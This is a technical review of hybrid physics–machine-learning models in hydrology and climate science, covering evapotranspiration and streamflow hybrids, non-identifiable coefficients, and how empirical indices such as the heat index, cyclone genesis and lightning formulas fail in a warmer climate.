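Evaporation from land depends partly on plants, which open and close the pores in their leaves. The usual formula is the Penman–Monteith equation:

$$LE=\frac{sA+\rho c_p D/r_a}{s+\gamma\,(1+r_s/r_a)}$$

$LE$ is the energy that evaporation uses, in W/m²; 28.5 W/m² sustained for a day evaporates about 1 mm of water. $A$ is the available energy, which is net radiation minus the heat that enters the soil, and $D$ measures how far the air is from saturation. The aerodynamic resistance $r_a$ describes how slowly the air carries vapour away, and the surface resistance $r_s$ describes how strongly leaves and soil limit evaporation. The other symbols stand for known properties of air and water vapour. No physical law gives $r_s$, so modellers usually estimate it with another empirical formula.

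In *Physics‐Constrained Machine Learning of Evapotranspiration*, Zhao, Gentine and colleagues (2019) instead used a neural network to predict the logarithm of the resistance $r_s$ from environmental conditions. The Penman–Monteith equation then converts the result into evaporation, as *Recent global decline in rainfall interception loss due to altered rainfall regimes* explains. The energy budget balances no matter what resistance the network predicts. At 82 sites with instruments that measure evaporation, the hybrid model was about as accurate on average as a plain network, but Zhao and colleagues report that it reproduced extremes better and extrapolated much better.

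A formula can help partly because it dampens errors in the coefficient. On a sunny day with 502 W/m² of available energy and fairly dry air, resistances of $r_a = 20$ and $r_s = 78$ seconds per metre (s/m) give an evaporation of about 334 W/m². Doubling $r_s$ lowers the evaporation to about 221 W/m², so a 100% error in the coefficient causes a 34% error in the result.

Kim, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-constrained evapotranspiration models with machine learning parameterization outperform pure machine learning*, tested whether this damping explains how well hybrids perform. They used 39,000 daily observations from 40 sites in the United States and Canada, and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each hybrid had one learned coefficient. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the quarter of the observations held back for testing.

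| Formula | Learned coefficient | Error (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.82 |
| Penman | Fraction of open-water evaporation | 19.14 |
| Priestley–Taylor | Fraction of potential evaporation | 18.60 |
| Penman–Monteith | Surface conductance, $1/r_s$ | 18.62 |
| Penman–Monteith for watered grass | Crop coefficient | 18.73 |
| Penman–Monteith with relative humidity | Humidity difference between surface and air | 18.26 |
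| Penman–Monteith with relative humidity | Humidity flux | 17.78 |

Learning the surface conductance, which is close to the design of Zhao and colleagues, lowered the error by only 1%. The best hybrid lowered it by 5.5%, and the Penman hybrid was worse than machine learning alone. The errors had a correlation of 0.93 with the sensitivity of evaporation to the learned coefficient. In the Penman hybrid, the coefficient multiplies the whole result, so a 10% error in the coefficient causes a 10% error in the result. In the two humidity hybrids, one term of the formula needs no learned coefficient, and machine learning supplies only what is added to that term.

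The random forest predicted the Penman coefficient more accurately than any other coefficient, but the hybrid that used it gave the least accurate evaporation estimates. Developers should therefore choose which coefficient to predict by its effect on the output rather than by how easily a network can predict it.

To test extremes, Kim and colleagues selected days when an input such as temperature, radiation or soil moisture was in the lowest or highest 3% for the site. The humidity-flux hybrid improved results most consistently, and still did when they narrowed the range to 2% or 1%. But the Priestley–Taylor hybrid was much worse than machine learning alone on days with very low temperature or radiation, because its formula has no term for the drying effect of moving air. A hybrid's advantage in extremes thus depends on whether its formula includes the processes that matter in those conditions.

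GLEAM, a widely used global evaporation model, is now a hybrid in its latest version. The US Department of Energy's *Hybrid Modeling Improves Predictions of How Water Moves from Land to Atmosphere* describes another hybrid, based on the Penman–Monteith equation, that consistently outperformed both physics-based and purely learned models at 47 sites.

### Many coefficients, one result

Good predictions do not show that the coefficients are right. A simple case is respiration, the carbon dioxide that plants and soil organisms give off. A common empirical formula is

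$$R = R_b\,Q_{10}^{(T-15)/10}$$

where $R_b$ is the respiration at 15 °C and $Q_{10}$ is the factor by which respiration grows for each 10 °C of warming. Suppose a developer fits a single value of $Q_{10}$ and lets a network predict $R_b$, which varies with soil moisture and plant growth. If the network also receives the temperature, the data cannot determine $Q_{10}$. For any other value $Q'$, the network can output

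$$R_b' = R_b\left(\frac{Q_{10}}{Q'}\right)^{(T-15)/10}$$

and the respiration stays exactly the same. The table shows this for a true $R_b$ of 2 and a true $Q_{10}$ of 2.

| Temperature | Respiration | $R_b$ if $Q_{10}=1$ | $R_b$ if $Q_{10}=2$ | $R_b$ if $Q_{10}=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 °C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With a $Q_{10}$ of 1, the formula has no temperature dependence and the network supplies the whole temperature effect, while with a $Q_{10}$ of 4, the formula overstates the effect and the network cancels the excess. Training may end at any of these values, depending on where it starts and how it proceeds. The values fit the data equally well but extrapolate differently. If the network's $R_b$ stays at its 25 °C value in hotter weather, the three versions predict a respiration of 4, 8 and 16 at 35 °C.

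The Penman–Monteith equation has the same problem when networks supply both resistances. For the sunny day described above, all of these pairs give 334 W/m²:

| $r_a$ (s/m) | $r_s$ (s/m) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 78 |
| 100 | 108 |
| 200 | 144 |

ElGhawi, Kraft and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid modeling of evapotranspiration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained two networks together, one for each resistance, at three forest and three grassland sites. The hybrid predicted evaporation well. $r_a$ should fall as the air becomes more turbulent, but the learned values did not follow this pattern, especially in forests. When they retrained the hybrid from five random starting points, $r_a$ was implausible every time, so agreement between training runs does not prove that a coefficient is right.

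### Narrowing down the coefficients

Restricting the inputs can help, because a network for $R_b$ that does not receive the temperature can't directly reproduce the effect of $Q_{10}$. But sunshine and the day of the year carry information about temperature, so the developer would have to remove or limit them too. The restriction can also introduce an error. If plant growth raises $R_b$ in warm months and the network has no input that describes growth, the fit will attribute that increase to $Q_{10}$.

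ElGhawi and colleagues had already separated the inputs in the hybrid that failed. The network for $r_a$ received only wind speed and a measure of turbulence, and the network for $r_s$ received neither. Separating them was not enough, probably because evaporation in forests depends little on $r_a$. In the sunny-day example, raising $r_a$ from 20 to 100 s/m while keeping $r_s$ at 78 changes the evaporation by only about 6%, so a wrong value adds little to the training error.

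They then tried two further remedies. One was a prior, an assumption about plausible values that they added to the loss as a penalty. It pulled $r_a$ weakly towards a conventional formula based on wind and turbulence. The other was a second observed target, the sensible heat flux, which is the heat that warms the air directly:

$$H=\frac{\rho c_p\,(T_s-T_a)}{r_a}$$

$T_s$ and $T_a$ are the temperatures of the surface and the air. This flux depends on $r_a$ but not directly on $r_s$. In the example, evaporation leaves 168 W/m² to heat the air. The surface must then be 2.9 °C warmer than the air if $r_a$ is 20, 15 °C warmer if $r_a$ is 100, and 29 °C warmer if $r_a$ is 200. Measurements of surface temperature and sensible heat can therefore distinguish pairs of $r_a$ and $r_s$ that give the same evaporation.

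Both remedies restored the expected relation between $r_a$ and turbulence, and the second target did so without any assumed formula for $r_a$. They reduced accuracy only slightly. For half-hourly evaporation in forests, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was 0.49 for the plain network and the original hybrid, 0.48 with the second target and 0.46 with the prior. In grasslands, the hybrid with the second target was about as accurate as the plain network and more accurate than the hybrid with the prior, possibly because the conventional formula is too rigid. The recovered resistances are plausible, but the sites had no direct measurements to check them against.

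### An LSTM that adjusts bucket models every day

In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) examined the problem at many more sites, using an LSTM to set the coefficients of bucket models in 671 British catchments. The LSTM takes the weather and fixed characteristics of the catchment, such as its soil and slope, as input and outputs new coefficients for each day. Training used data from 1980 to 1997 and minimized only the error in streamflow. The test used data from 1998 to 2008.

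They compared three bucket models:

- **SHM** is a realistic model with eight coefficients and separate stores for soil water and for fast, medium and slow flow.
- **Bucket** has a single store and two coefficients.
- **Nonsense** has five coefficients and puts the stores in a deliberately wrong order. Rain enters the slow groundwater store first, then moves up through the soil and from there into the river.

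*To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the same three models. The later study repeated the comparison with a slightly different training procedure. The table gives the median NSEs from both studies, as Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report them.

| Model | Fixed coefficients, 2024 | LSTM coefficients, 2024 | Fixed coefficients, 2026 | LSTM coefficients, 2026 |
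|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.760 | 0.844 | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.590 | 0.857 | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.510 | 0.797 | 0.511 | 0.801 |
| LSTM alone | – | 0.870 | – | 0.865 |

When an LSTM set its coefficients, even the Nonsense model scored higher than the realistic model with fixed coefficients. The single-bucket model scored higher than the realistic model when an LSTM set the coefficients of both, and no hybrid scored as high as the LSTM alone. A hybrid's high score is therefore poor evidence that its structure is right.

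### Measuring how much the network compensates

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues reasoned that a correct formula needs only constant coefficients, while a wrong one makes the LSTM keep changing them. They measured this activity by its entropy, a measure of how widely values spread. Entropy is 0 when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −2.3 when they are spread evenly over a tenth of that range. It falls without limit as the values approach a constant.

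They first applied the measure to artificial rivers, where they knew the right answer. The true model was a single store with the outflow

$$Q=\frac{S^{1.2}}{24}$$

where $S$ is the stored water. They calculated streamflow with this model from real rainfall and potential evapotranspiration, added no measurement errors, and trained an LSTM with several versions of the formula.

| Formula given to the LSTM | What happened to the coefficients | Entropy compared with a plain LSTM |
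|---|---|---|
| The true one | Nearly constant, at the true values | Lower |
| The true one with an unnecessary threshold | Threshold went to zero, the others to their true values | Lower |
| One store with outflow $S/k$ and an overflow | $k$ changed with the flow | Higher |
| Two stores, each with outflow $S/k$ | Both values of $k$ changed with the flow | Higher |

In the third case, the LSTM compensated for the false formula by learning a high $k$ at low flow and a low $k$ at high flow. For $S/k$ to equal the true outflow, $k$ has to be $24\,S^{-0.2}$, which is 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. All versions reproduced the streamflow almost perfectly, so one could not tell the true formula from the false ones by their NSE.

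The table gives the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes the coefficients. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues first measured the entropy of the coefficients themselves, but this made the formula with the unnecessary threshold look better than the true one. An extra coefficient that hardly changes lowers the total, so these entropies can't be compared between formulas with different numbers of coefficients. Using the hidden states avoids this problem because every network in a comparison has the same number of them.

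In the British catchments, the median entropy was −151 for the LSTM alone, compared with −128 for the Nonsense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the Bucket hybrid. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments, which suggests that the prescribed structures usually made the LSTM's task harder. All three structures helped in only 11 catchments, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest entropy in 8.

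These numbers should be read with some caution because the artificial tests compared models of equal accuracy, while the British hybrids differed in accuracy, as Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge. Low entropy also does not mean a structure is realistic. The Nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy of the three hybrids but the worst scores, apparently because the LSTM could easily turn its chain of stores into something more useful.

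Giving the LSTM less freedom did not solve the problem. When it could change only one of SHM's eight coefficients, the model scored slightly higher than the fixed model but lower than the full hybrid. The entropy was higher than when the LSTM could change all eight, probably because it had to correct every fault through a single coefficient.

### How the LSTM bypassed the stores

To see what the LSTM had done, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues plotted the coefficients and the stored water over time for one catchment, where all the hybrids predicted streamflow about equally well.

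In the Nonsense hybrid, the soil store releases any water above its capacity at once. The LSTM made this capacity follow the amount of water in the store. If the store holds 80 mm and its capacity is also 80 mm, another 10 mm runs straight through, whereas a store with a capacity of 400 mm could hold it. The average capacity was 84 mm, compared with 399 mm in the version with fixed coefficients. The LSTM also adjusted the outflow from the groundwater store so that its contents hardly changed, and increased that outflow sharply during a flood in January 2005. Together, the three stores worked roughly like a single store with a delay.

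The realistic model, SHM, also changed in its hybrid version. Its slow-flow store went unused and its medium-flow store barely varied, so most of the water left through the fast-flow store. The fixed SHM had already predicted this river well, and the hybrid gave similar streamflow, so the difference was visible only in plots of the stores and coefficients.

Such a model still conserves water, as the mass-conserving LSTM does, but a store labelled "groundwater" may not behave like groundwater. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, a summary of the work, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) advise developers to check what happens inside a hybrid before calling it interpretable. They also suggest that a bypassed store can point to a simpler model that suits the catchment better.

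### Calibration without a network can mislead too

Misleading coefficients also occur in ordinary bucket models. Janssen and Yang (2026), in *Beware of complexity bias*, used HBV, a popular bucket model with 15 coefficients, to generate artificial streamflow for 401 US catchments. They added random errors and calibrated the same model on the result. Because the model's structure was exactly right, the calibration should have recovered the original coefficients.

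Some calibrated coefficients were consistently wrong. HBV produces fast flow only when a water store rises above a threshold, and another coefficient sets how quickly that water drains. If the true threshold is so high that the store never reaches it, the drainage coefficient has no effect. Lowering the threshold until the store exceeds it during a few floods lets the calibration use the drainage coefficient to fit those floods, including their measurement errors. The calibrated thresholds were too low in most regions. For a similar reason, the temperature threshold for snow was too high in warm places such as Texas. In about 90% of the trials, the calibrated coefficients fitted the training period better than the true ones did, but the test period worse.

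Penalties on how often the model used these optional coefficients, and on the size of a few coefficients, removed much of the bias but barely improved the forecasts. With real streamflow, a standard penalty raised the median NSE by less than 0.01. The biases were larger when the model was calibrated on less data, and Janssen and Yang warn that hybrids which fit many coefficients to short records may have them too.

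### The case for hybrid river models

Developers of hybrids also point to what the models provide besides streamflow. *Reclaiming First Principles* (Vrugt, Frame and Bollman, 2026) notes that hybrids can match or approach the accuracy of LSTMs while also giving the amount of water in each store and the flows between stores. A water manager can therefore get a snowpack estimate without training a second model to extract it from an LSTM.

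Álvarez Chaves and colleagues summarise the evidence that these internal values are meaningful. When Tsai and colleagues (2021) trained a network to set HBV's coefficients for many catchments together, the coefficients varied smoothly from place to place, whereas calibrating each catchment separately often gives erratic values. The hybrids of Feng and colleagues (2022) were not trained on evaporation or the groundwater share of streamflow, but their estimates of both agreed with independent data. Later versions worked in catchments without river gauges and across the globe, where their evaporation estimates correlated with those from satellites.

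The agreement with untrained variables is weaker evidence than it seems. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that hybrids with an unrealistic structure could also correlate well with outside data. Evaporation has a strong seasonal cycle, which many structures could reproduce. A more demanding test would check whether a hybrid also predicts departures from that cycle, and does so better than one with a deliberately wrong structure.

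All the catchments in the British test had also supplied training data, so the results neither support nor refute the argument that a realistic structure helps on rivers with no streamflow record. The study also leaves open whether hybrids do better when data are scarce or when they train on several observed variables at once.

For streamflow in catchments with long records, an LSTM alone is simpler and scored higher than a hybrid. A hybrid is worth the extra work when someone needs its internal values, but those values need their own checks. For example, snow measurements can test the snow store, and a plot of each store beside its coefficients can show whether the network is bypassing that store.

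## Preparing for conditions outside the formula's range

An empirical formula still returns numbers when the weather moves outside the conditions it was fitted to, and those numbers look no different from valid ones. In a ten-day forecast this happens mainly in rare extremes, but in a simulation of a warmer climate it can happen every summer. Researchers have measured such failures in several indices, but they have mostly tested the formula alone and seldom as part of a neural network.

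### What a formula layer does beyond its range

A formula layer is usually the last step of a network, so no learned layer comes after it to correct its errors. If the formula gives values 10% too low in extreme heat, the network's output will be 10% too low even when it predicts temperature and humidity perfectly. A developer can add learned layers after the formula, but they will correct the error only if the training data contain enough cases of extreme heat.

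The effect on training depends on where the target values come from. If the developers computed them with the same formula, forecast and target share the error, and the loss can be zero for a wrong value. If the targets are measurements, the loss includes the error, but the formula has no weights for training to change. The gradient passes through the formula to the earlier layers, so training changes the formula's inputs to bring its result closer to the measurement. The network then mispredicts a variable it could have predicted correctly. The output still satisfies the formula exactly, so checking the residual doesn't reveal the error.

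### A humidity cap that fails in cold air

A limit on relative humidity shows how this works in numbers. Cloud droplets can stay liquid far below 0 °C, and air needs more vapour to be saturated over liquid water than over ice. Lu and Romps (2022), in *Extending the Heat Index*, use a saturation formula with one branch for liquid water above freezing and another for ice below it. Extending the liquid branch below freezing gives these values:

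| Temperature | Saturation over liquid (Pa) | Saturation over ice (Pa) | Humidity of liquid-saturated air, relative to ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 286 | 260 | 110.2% |
| −20 °C | 126 | 103 | 121.5% |
| −30 °C | 51 | 38 | 134.0% |

In a cloud of liquid droplets at −20 °C, the humidity relative to ice is about 121%. It can also exceed 100% in clear air in the upper troposphere, which is why some aircraft leave long-lasting contrails. A hard constraint that caps humidity relative to ice at 100% rules out these real states. At −20 °C, it would remove 18% of the vapour from a correct prediction of liquid-saturated air.

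Now suppose the network predicts the temperature and a relative humidity of up to 100% over ice, and a layer computes the vapour pressure from the two. The true vapour pressure in the cloud is 126 Pa, but at −20 °C the layer can give no more than 103 Pa. It reaches 126 Pa only if the network predicts −18 °C. If the loss treats a 1 °C error in temperature as equal to a 10% error in vapour pressure, the loss is lowest when the predicted temperature is about 0.9 °C too high and the vapour pressure is still 10% too low. An unconstrained network could have predicted both correctly.

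### The heat index in extreme heat

The heat index used in the United States comes from a model of the human body that Robert Steadman published in 1979. The model calculates how a healthy adult walking in the shade would keep a stable body temperature, first by wearing less clothing and then by sending more blood to the skin. The heat index is the air temperature that would require the same response at a fixed vapour pressure of 1,600 Pa.

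Steadman's model fails in hot, humid air because it gives a vapour pressure at the skin above the saturation value. Lu and Romps show that at 80% humidity the heat index is defined only between about 15 and 31 °C. It is also undefined at 35 °C and 65% humidity, conditions that occur in heat waves.

Forecasters rarely use the model itself. The National Weather Service fitted a polynomial to Steadman's table of results, with temperature $T$ in Fahrenheit and relative humidity $R$ in per cent:

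$$HI=c_0+c_1T+c_2R+c_3TR+c_4T^2+c_5R^2+c_6T^2R+c_7TR^2+c_8T^2R^2$$

The National Weather Service gives the error of this fit as ±1.3 °F (0.7 °C). According to the Weather Prediction Center's *The Heat Index Equation*, the polynomial is not valid for extreme conditions beyond Steadman's data, but forecasters and researchers have used it in those conditions for decades.

Lu and Romps fixed the model by letting excess sweat drip off the skin, which keeps the vapour pressure at or below saturation. The extended index agrees with Steadman's wherever his is defined, and it covers every combination of temperature and humidity. *Chronically underestimated* (Romps and Lu, 2022) then used it to recalculate the heat index during US heat waves from 1984 to 2020. In 19 of the 20 most severe heat waves, the polynomial's peak value was 10 to 13 °C below the extended index's peak.

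The Chicago heat wave of July 1995 shows how abruptly the error can grow. Both of the city's airports recorded 37.8 °C.

| Airport | Relative humidity | Polynomial | Extended index |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hare | 50% | 48 °C | 51 °C |
| Midway | 55% | 51 °C | 61 °C |

At Midway, the extended index corresponds to a skin blood flow 170% above normal, whereas the polynomial's value implies an increase of only 90%. The polynomial's slope is also wrong, since five more percentage points of humidity raise the polynomial by 3 °C but the extended index by 10 °C. If a network contained the polynomial but was trained on the extended index, its gradient would understate how much an error in humidity matters in such air.

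Warming would make these conditions common. At a measurement site in the US Southern Great Plains, Lu and Romps found that heat and humidity left the original index undefined at some point on 0.9% of summer days from 2012 to 2021. When they added 5 °C to the temperatures and kept the relative humidity the same, the share of such days rose to 39%. Adding 10 °C raised it to 91%.

### Cyclone indices that disagree about the future

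The heat index at least has an underlying model that researchers can repair. No complete theory explains how many tropical cyclones form, so several genesis indices can fit the past equally well and diverge in a warmer climate. In 2020, Lee, Camargo and colleagues, in *Statistical-dynamical downscaling projections of tropical cyclone activity in a warming climate*, showed how far apart two versions of the same index can end up. Their storm model starts weak vortices at a rate

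$$\mu=\exp(b+b_\eta\eta+b_HH+b_P\,PI+b_SS)$$

where $\eta$ is the spin of the lower atmosphere, $PI$ is the potential intensity (a theoretical upper limit on a storm's wind speed), $S$ is the wind shear and $H$ is a measure of humidity. In one version, $H$ is the column relative humidity, which is the water vapour in a column of air as a percentage of what the column could hold. In the other, it is the saturation deficit, the amount of vapour that is missing.

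Today the two measures have very similar maps, because air with a low relative humidity also has a large deficit, but they diverge as the air warms. Suppose a column could hold 60 mm of water and holds 45 mm, so its relative humidity is 75% and its deficit is 15 mm. If the air warms by 3 °C and its capacity grows by 7% per degree, it can hold 73.5 mm. At an unchanged relative humidity of 75%, the deficit is then 18.4 mm. *Tropical cyclone genesis potential using a ventilated potential intensity* (Chavas, Camargo and Tippett, 2024) lists coefficients for the deficit version in which each extra millimetre lowers the genesis rate by about 7%. The warming therefore cuts genesis by 22% through the humidity term of the deficit version, but has no effect through that of the relative humidity version.

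Lee and colleagues ran both versions with the output of six climate models under strong warming, simulating each year from 1981 to 2100 a total of 120 times. By 2100, the relative humidity version produced roughly 35 more storms a year than in the historical period, and the deficit version about 60 fewer. For comparison, the world has about 85 tropical cyclones a year. The choice of climate model changed the size of each version's trend but never its sign. The number of major hurricanes rose from 20 to 32 a year in the relative humidity version and fell from 20 to 8 in the deficit version.

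Past storms could not show which version was better, because Lee and colleagues had scaled both to the observed number of storms in each ocean basin, which made their historical averages agree. A theoretical argument supports the deficit version, as does one high-resolution climate model in which the number of storms fell. But other high-resolution models produce more storms, and Lee and colleagues declined to give either version a probability. Some results hold in both versions, including a larger share of intense storms.

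Later evidence leans towards an increase in the number of storms, at least in the Atlantic. *Climate change signal in Atlantic tropical cyclones today and near future* (Lee, Sobel and colleagues, 2023) found that observations fit simulations with such an increase better than simulations without one, though not by much.

Chavas and colleagues took a different approach and looked for a humidity term with a firmer basis in theory. Wind shear can blow dry air into the core of a storm and weaken it. They combined potential intensity, shear and dryness into one quantity, the ventilated potential intensity $vPI$, which estimates how strong a storm could become despite this dry air. Their index is

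$$GPI_v=(135.5\;vPI\;\eta_c)^{4.90}\cos\phi$$

where $\eta_c$ is the spin of the lower atmosphere up to a fixed maximum and $\phi$ is the latitude. They fitted it to storms and ERA5 data from 1981 to 2020. Under a middle scenario, the index rises by 2 to 23% by the end of the century, depending on the basin, and under the strongest warming by 22 to 62%.

This makes an increase more plausible, but the new index is still an extrapolation. Chavas and colleagues have no physical explanation for the exponent of 4.90, which turns a 10% rise in $vPI$ into a 60% rise in the index. For 1981 to 2020, their index also underestimates the number of storms in the eastern North Pacific by about 30 to 70% during the main storm season. They caution that all such indices are inherently uncertain when applied to a future climate.

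Another drawback of the index as a formula layer is that $vPI$ drops abruptly from 58% of the potential intensity to zero once the inflow of dry air passes a threshold. This jump causes the same difficulty for gradient descent as the thresholds in the US fire index.

### Lightning from cloud height, ice or storm energy

Most climate models estimate lightning from the height of cloud tops, using a formula in which the flash rate over land grows with about the fifth power of the height. Finney, Doherty and colleagues (2018), in *A projected decrease in lightning under climate change*, compared it with a formula based on ice, because thunderclouds become charged when ice particles collide:

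$$f=A\,\frac{q\,\Phi}{c}$$

Here $q$ is the cloud ice per kilogram of air, $\Phi$ is the upward flow of air, and $c$ is the share of the area that clouds cover, all at one level in the middle of the troposphere. The coefficient $A$ comes from satellite observations of lightning and is about seven times larger over land than over sea.

Romps, Seeley and colleagues (2014) proposed a third formula in *Projected increase in lightning strikes in the United States*. It multiplies the precipitation rate by the convective available potential energy, which measures how strongly rising air can accelerate. According to Earth Magazine's *More warming may mean more lightning*, they tested it on 2011 data for the contiguous United States. The product explained 77% of the variance in the number of lightning flashes that reached the ground.

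| Formula | Change in global lightning by 2100 | Change over the US per degree of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-top height | +43% | +14.2% |
| Upward flow of ice | −15% | +3.4% |
| Storm energy times precipitation | not estimated | +12% |

The first two formulas ran in the same climate model with the same weather, and Finney and colleagues scaled both to the same amount of present-day lightning. The difference in trend therefore comes from the formulas. Tropical cloud tops rose by 900 m, or 7%. Since $1.07^5$ is 1.40, that rise gives a 40% increase, which accounts for most of the 43%. Meanwhile, the tropical clouds contained less ice at the levels where charging takes place, and less air rose through them.

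The formulas disagree mainly in the tropics, where most lightning occurs. Over the United States all three give an increase, so the results of Romps and colleagues do not contradict a global decline. The ice formula matches the present map of lightning better than the cloud-height formula does, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.65. Finney and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a correct trend, and that climate models simulate cloud ice poorly.

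The ice formula also assumes the present climate in a less obvious way, because it takes its inputs at a pressure of 440 hPa, and the zone where ice forms moves up as the atmosphere warms. Finney and colleagues therefore placed the input level a third of the way, in pressure, from the freezing level to the top of the troposphere, which put it at 390 hPa in 2100. When they left it at 440 hPa, the decline was about 41% instead of 15%.

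### Evaporation calculated from temperature alone

The fourth formula shows that a relation can fail at perfectly ordinary temperatures. The Palmer Drought Severity Index keeps a running balance between rain and potential evaporation. Many older calculations took the potential evaporation from a formula that Charles Thornthwaite published in 1948 and had fitted to measurements from the United States. For a 30-day month with 12 hours of daylight, it gives, in millimetres,

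$$E_p=16\left(\frac{10\,T}{I}\right)^{a}$$

where $T$ is the month's average temperature in °C, and $I$ and $a$ depend on the normal temperatures of the place over the year.

For a place that is normally at 20 °C all year, $I$ is 97.9 and $a$ is 2.14, so the formula gives 74 mm a month. If one month is at 21 °C while $I$ and $a$ keep their normal values, the formula gives 82 mm, an increase of 11%. For the same warming of well-watered grass, the Penman–Monteith equation gives an increase of only 2 or 3% if sunlight, wind and relative humidity don't change.

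Thornthwaite's formula estimates evaporation from temperature. This works over the seasonal cycle because warm months are also sunny, and sunlight supplies most of the energy that evaporates water. Greenhouse warming raises the temperature without a matching increase in sunlight, so the formula overestimates how much evaporation will increase.

*Little change in global drought over the past 60 years* (Sheffield, Wood and Roderick, 2012) calculated the Palmer index with both evaporation formulas. It concluded that the temperature formula had exaggerated the increase in drought since 1950 and that the more physical calculation showed little change. *Global warming and changes in drought* (Trenberth, Dai and colleagues, 2014) also traced part of the disagreement about past drought to differences between rainfall records.

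### From the formula to a network that contains it

All these comparisons tested formulas without a neural network, but the results carry over to a network that computes the index in its last layer, because that layer applies the same formula. A network that correctly forecasts 37.8 °C and 55% humidity at Midway and then applies the official polynomial will output an index of 51 °C.

Other consequences are inferences. A network trained on recorded storms with one of the two genesis indices built in would probably reproduce that index's trend, since both indices fit the record. If the network could also adjust the index's coefficients, it might compensate in ways that no one can predict from the formula alone. The cold cloud example likewise shows where the loss is lowest, but a real network must also fit millions of other cases with the same weights, so its bias may be smaller.

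Few studies have tested this directly in networks, and the closest tests involve other formulas. Kim and colleagues' Priestley–Taylor hybrid did much worse than machine learning alone on very cold or dim days, when a process missing from its formula mattered most. In Wang and Gupta's river model, a cap on water loss lowered the worst year's score until they made other parts more flexible. The Swiss test without summer data addressed a different problem, because the humidity formula stayed valid and only the network was working outside its range.

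The same difficulty remains when a neural network replaces the formula. In *XAI-GPI*, Dainelli, Pérez-Aracil and colleagues replaced the fixed genesis index with a small network that selects its own inputs for each ocean basin. It reproduced the year-to-year changes in storm numbers better than conventional indices. But it was trained on data from 1980 to 2021, and its possible inputs include sea surface temperature, which will move outside the range of those years as the oceans warm. The two versions of Lee and colleagues' index show that a better fit to past variability is not evidence about the long-term trend.

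### Flagging inputs outside the range

The simplest safeguard is to check whether each input lies within the formula's valid range and mark the output when it doesn't. This takes almost no computation and leaves the forecast unchanged. Developers can also count the marks to see how often they rely on extrapolation, which happened on 39% of summer days in the Great Plains example.

The check has to test the inputs together. Steadman's range includes 35 °C in dry air and 65% humidity in cooler air, but not 35 °C at 65% humidity. Separate limits for each variable would miss that combination. Developers can instead store the boundary as a curve or measure how far a new combination lies from the nearest ones in the data.

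The check should also use the formula's inputs rather than its result. At 0 °C and 70% humidity, the heat index polynomial gives 74 °C. Romps and Lu note that a program that uses the polynomial's result to choose between the polynomial and a simpler formula would accept this value, because it is above the threshold for hot weather. The Weather Prediction Center describes a procedure that avoids this error by calculating the simpler formula first.

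A flag for unfamiliar inputs misses cases where a familiar input no longer relates to other variables as it did in the data. A month at 21 °C is well within Thornthwaite's range, so a flag would miss a change in how sunlight varies with temperature. A column relative humidity of 75% is normal in the tropics both now and in a warmer climate, so a flag would also miss a change in how the saturation deficit varies with relative humidity.

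### Running rival formulas side by side

Developers can detect this second kind of failure by calculating the index with two or more formulas that fit the past about equally well. This adds very little computation if the network derives the index in its last step. But if the formula is in the middle of the network or supplies a training target, developers have to train the network separately with each formula.

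The formulas should differ in the assumption that is in doubt. Two genesis indices that both use relative humidity could agree closely and still share an error. For lightning, formulas based on cloud height and storm energy both gave large increases over the United States, and only the comparison with an ice-based formula showed how uncertain the global trend was.

Averaging the competing projections can be misleading. Lee and colleagues point out that the average of their two sets of simulations falls where no individual simulation does. An increase of 35 storms and a decrease of 60 average to a modest decline, which neither index produces. They recommend presenting the two outcomes as separate storylines, each with its own consequences for coasts, and do not assign probabilities. New observations can later change how plausible each outcome looks, but the Atlantic study suggests this happens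 slowly.

### Fading corrections and softer constraints

A developer who trusts a formula's behaviour in new conditions more than the network's can combine them as

$$\hat{y}=f(x)+w(x)\,c(x)$$

where $f$ is the formula, $c$ is a learned correction, and the weight $w$ is 1 within the training range and falls smoothly to 0 outside it. The network improves the formula where it has data and loses its influence where it would have to guess. The smooth transition avoids a jump in the forecast and keeps the gradient usable.

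The accuracy of this design depends on the formula that remains as $w$ falls. The design suits the Magnus formula, which stays accurate at temperatures somewhat above those in a station's record. It would make results from the heat index polynomial less accurate, because it would remove a useful correction just as the polynomial began to fail. Replacing the polynomial with the extended index is a better remedy. Developers also have to choose by hand how quickly $w$ falls, since they have no training data outside the range to fit it to.

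A soft constraint lets the network depart from a doubtful formula where the formula doesn't fit the data. In the liquid cloud at −20 °C, the true relative humidity is 121.5%. Suppose the loss is the squared error in relative humidity plus a penalty on the squared excess over 100%. The loss is lowest at 117% if the penalty has a quarter of the weight of the error, and at 111% if the two have equal weight. The bias is smaller than a hard cap would cause, but it remains.

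A penalty also acts only during training. If the training data contain no liquid clouds at −20 °C, the network never learns when to exceed 100%, and its forecast for such a cloud depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

A looser hard constraint is often better. For example, capping humidity at saturation over liquid water would allow relative humidity over ice to reach 121.5% at −20 °C, so it would alter almost no real states. But it would also miss some unrealistic states, such as 115% relative humidity over ice inside a dense ice cloud, where the crystals should have taken up the excess vapour.

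### Rescaling the inputs for a warmer climate

The remaining safeguard changes the inputs so that their values in a warmer climate stay close to those in the training data. By the Magnus formula, air at 27 °C and 80% relative humidity has a vapour pressure of 28.5 hPa, and saturated air at the same temperature has 35.6 hPa. After 4 °C of warming, air at 80% relative humidity has 35.9 hPa. If the network's input is the amount of vapour, its value for ordinary humid air is now higher than it was for saturated air before the warming, whereas an input of relative humidity stays at 80%.

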